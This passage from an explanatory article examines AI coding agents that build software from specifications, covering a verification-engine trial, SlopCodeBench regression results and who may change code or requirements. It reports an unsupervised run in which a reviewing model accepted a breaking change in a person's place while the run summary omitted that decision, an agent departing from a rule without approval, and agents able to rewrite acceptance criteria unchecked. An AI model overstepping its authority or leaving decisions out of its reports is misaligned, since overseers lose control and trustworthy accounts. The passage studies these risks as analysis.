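A reviewing model then compared the game with its written goal and found three gaps. No test would have failed if the game had stored data between runs or used the network, and one promised behaviour was missing from the specification. After a revision, the model found a gap it hadn't reported in its first review: no test would fail if the secret number never changed. A third review found no gaps. The same model had written the specifications and code, so it may have overlooked the same problems when reviewing them.

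Agents also built the game twice from the same goal. The supervised run took 15 minutes and produced 130 tests, while the unsupervised run took 32 minutes and produced 229. Both passed the engine's checks and left a decision for a person.

The trial shows that the software works on a small project and that its checks can pass while requirements remain untested. But Grabowski didn't compare the engine with ordinary development or plant disagreements to see how many the engine caught. The trial also used a new game, which had no old specifications to contradict, so it can't show whether the engine prevents drift over several years.

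### A specification that changes at every step

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when agents keep extending their own code. The first version of the benchmark had 20 problems divided into 93 checkpoints, and the current one has 36 problems and 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent gets a new specification and its code from the previous checkpoint, but not the earlier conversation or the tests.

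In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching code. The first specification covers plain text searches in Python files. Later ones add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, then automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent that built the first version around Python has to rework it at the second checkpoint.

A checkpoint counts as solved only if the program passes the new tests and all the tests from earlier checkpoints. The table compares this strict score with two looser ones, in per cent. Core tests cover only behaviour that the specification states or demonstrates. The GPT-6 Astra figures come from a Snorkel AI leaderboard.

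| Model | Checkpoints | All tests, old and new | New tests only | New core tests only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93 | 17.2 | 21.5 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 196 | 14.8 | 28.1 | 66.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 196 | 16.3 | 31.6 | 69.4 |

GPT-6 Astra passed the new tests at 62 checkpoints, but at 30 of those it failed at least one old test. One mistake can account for several of these failures, because an unfixed mistake from the second checkpoint makes the agent fail the strict measure at every later one. The tests also cover edge cases the agents had to infer, so some failures may come from reasonable readings of the text. Still, judging only the latest request would make the agent look almost twice as successful as it was.

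The shop can run its old tests after every change, which the agents in this experiment couldn't do, but it would also have to keep those tests up to date. The first specification for the search tool said to ignore every file that wasn't Python, so a test could correctly have expected no matches in a JavaScript file. That test would have become wrong when the second specification added JavaScript. In the cart-policy case, the outdated tests passed because the code was outdated too. With the search tool, correct code would fail the outdated test, and an agent told to make all the tests pass might undo the new feature.

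Orlanski and colleagues also measured how much of each program's complexity sat in a few tangled functions. They call this "erosion", though Perry and Wolf use that word for breaking architectural rules. Erosion increased in 77 per cent of runs. Asking for cleaner code reduced it but lowered the strict score by 2.4 percentage points on average. Erosion had almost no correlation with whether an agent passed the next checkpoint (−0.018), so the results don't support the idea that tangled code caused the failures. It was weakly associated with higher costs at the next checkpoint.

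### Who may change the code or the text

When a check finds that the specification and the code disagree, someone still has to decide which one to change, as with the 30- and 60-minute login sessions. In the cart-policy case, the 90 days were deliberate, so the code was wrong.

Grabowski assigns this authority by how far a change reaches and how hard it is to undo. Agents may revise a node's internal design, but a person decides on the program's main boundaries, public promises and general rules. An agent that needs such a decision can file a request, which keeps its node from becoming "verified" until somebody answers. Grabowski added these requests after an agent in an early run departed from a rule and explained why in prose that no check covered.

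The division has a weak point, because the engine accepts changes to acceptance criteria if its other checks pass and lists them for a person to read afterwards. If the 30-minute login limit appeared only in those criteria, an agent could rewrite it without anyone's prior approval. Agarwal and colleagues recommend instead that people write or approve the acceptance criteria, even when agents produce everything else. Their advice seems better here, because a number like 30 is most likely to appear in the criteria.

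Teams can also let a model make the decision. In the unsupervised run of the guessing game, the reviewing model took the person's place and accepted a breaking change, with a stated confidence of 0.70. The run's closing summary omitted that decision, but a later check found it, and Grabowski has since fixed the summary.

People who are given authority don't always use it. Most of the tool users Agarwal and colleagues interviewed read specifications only partly or left the review to other agents. In the repositories, bots wrote 68.5 per cent of the comments attached to lines of a specification, though people may have discussed the text elsewhere.

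The shop could record beside each requirement who may change it. The programmer could choose how the export fetches its rows, and the accountant who uses the file could choose between 30 and 60 days. When returned orders start to appear in the file, the programmer can remove them in a minute, but the person responsible for the shop's revenue figures has to decide whether they belong there.
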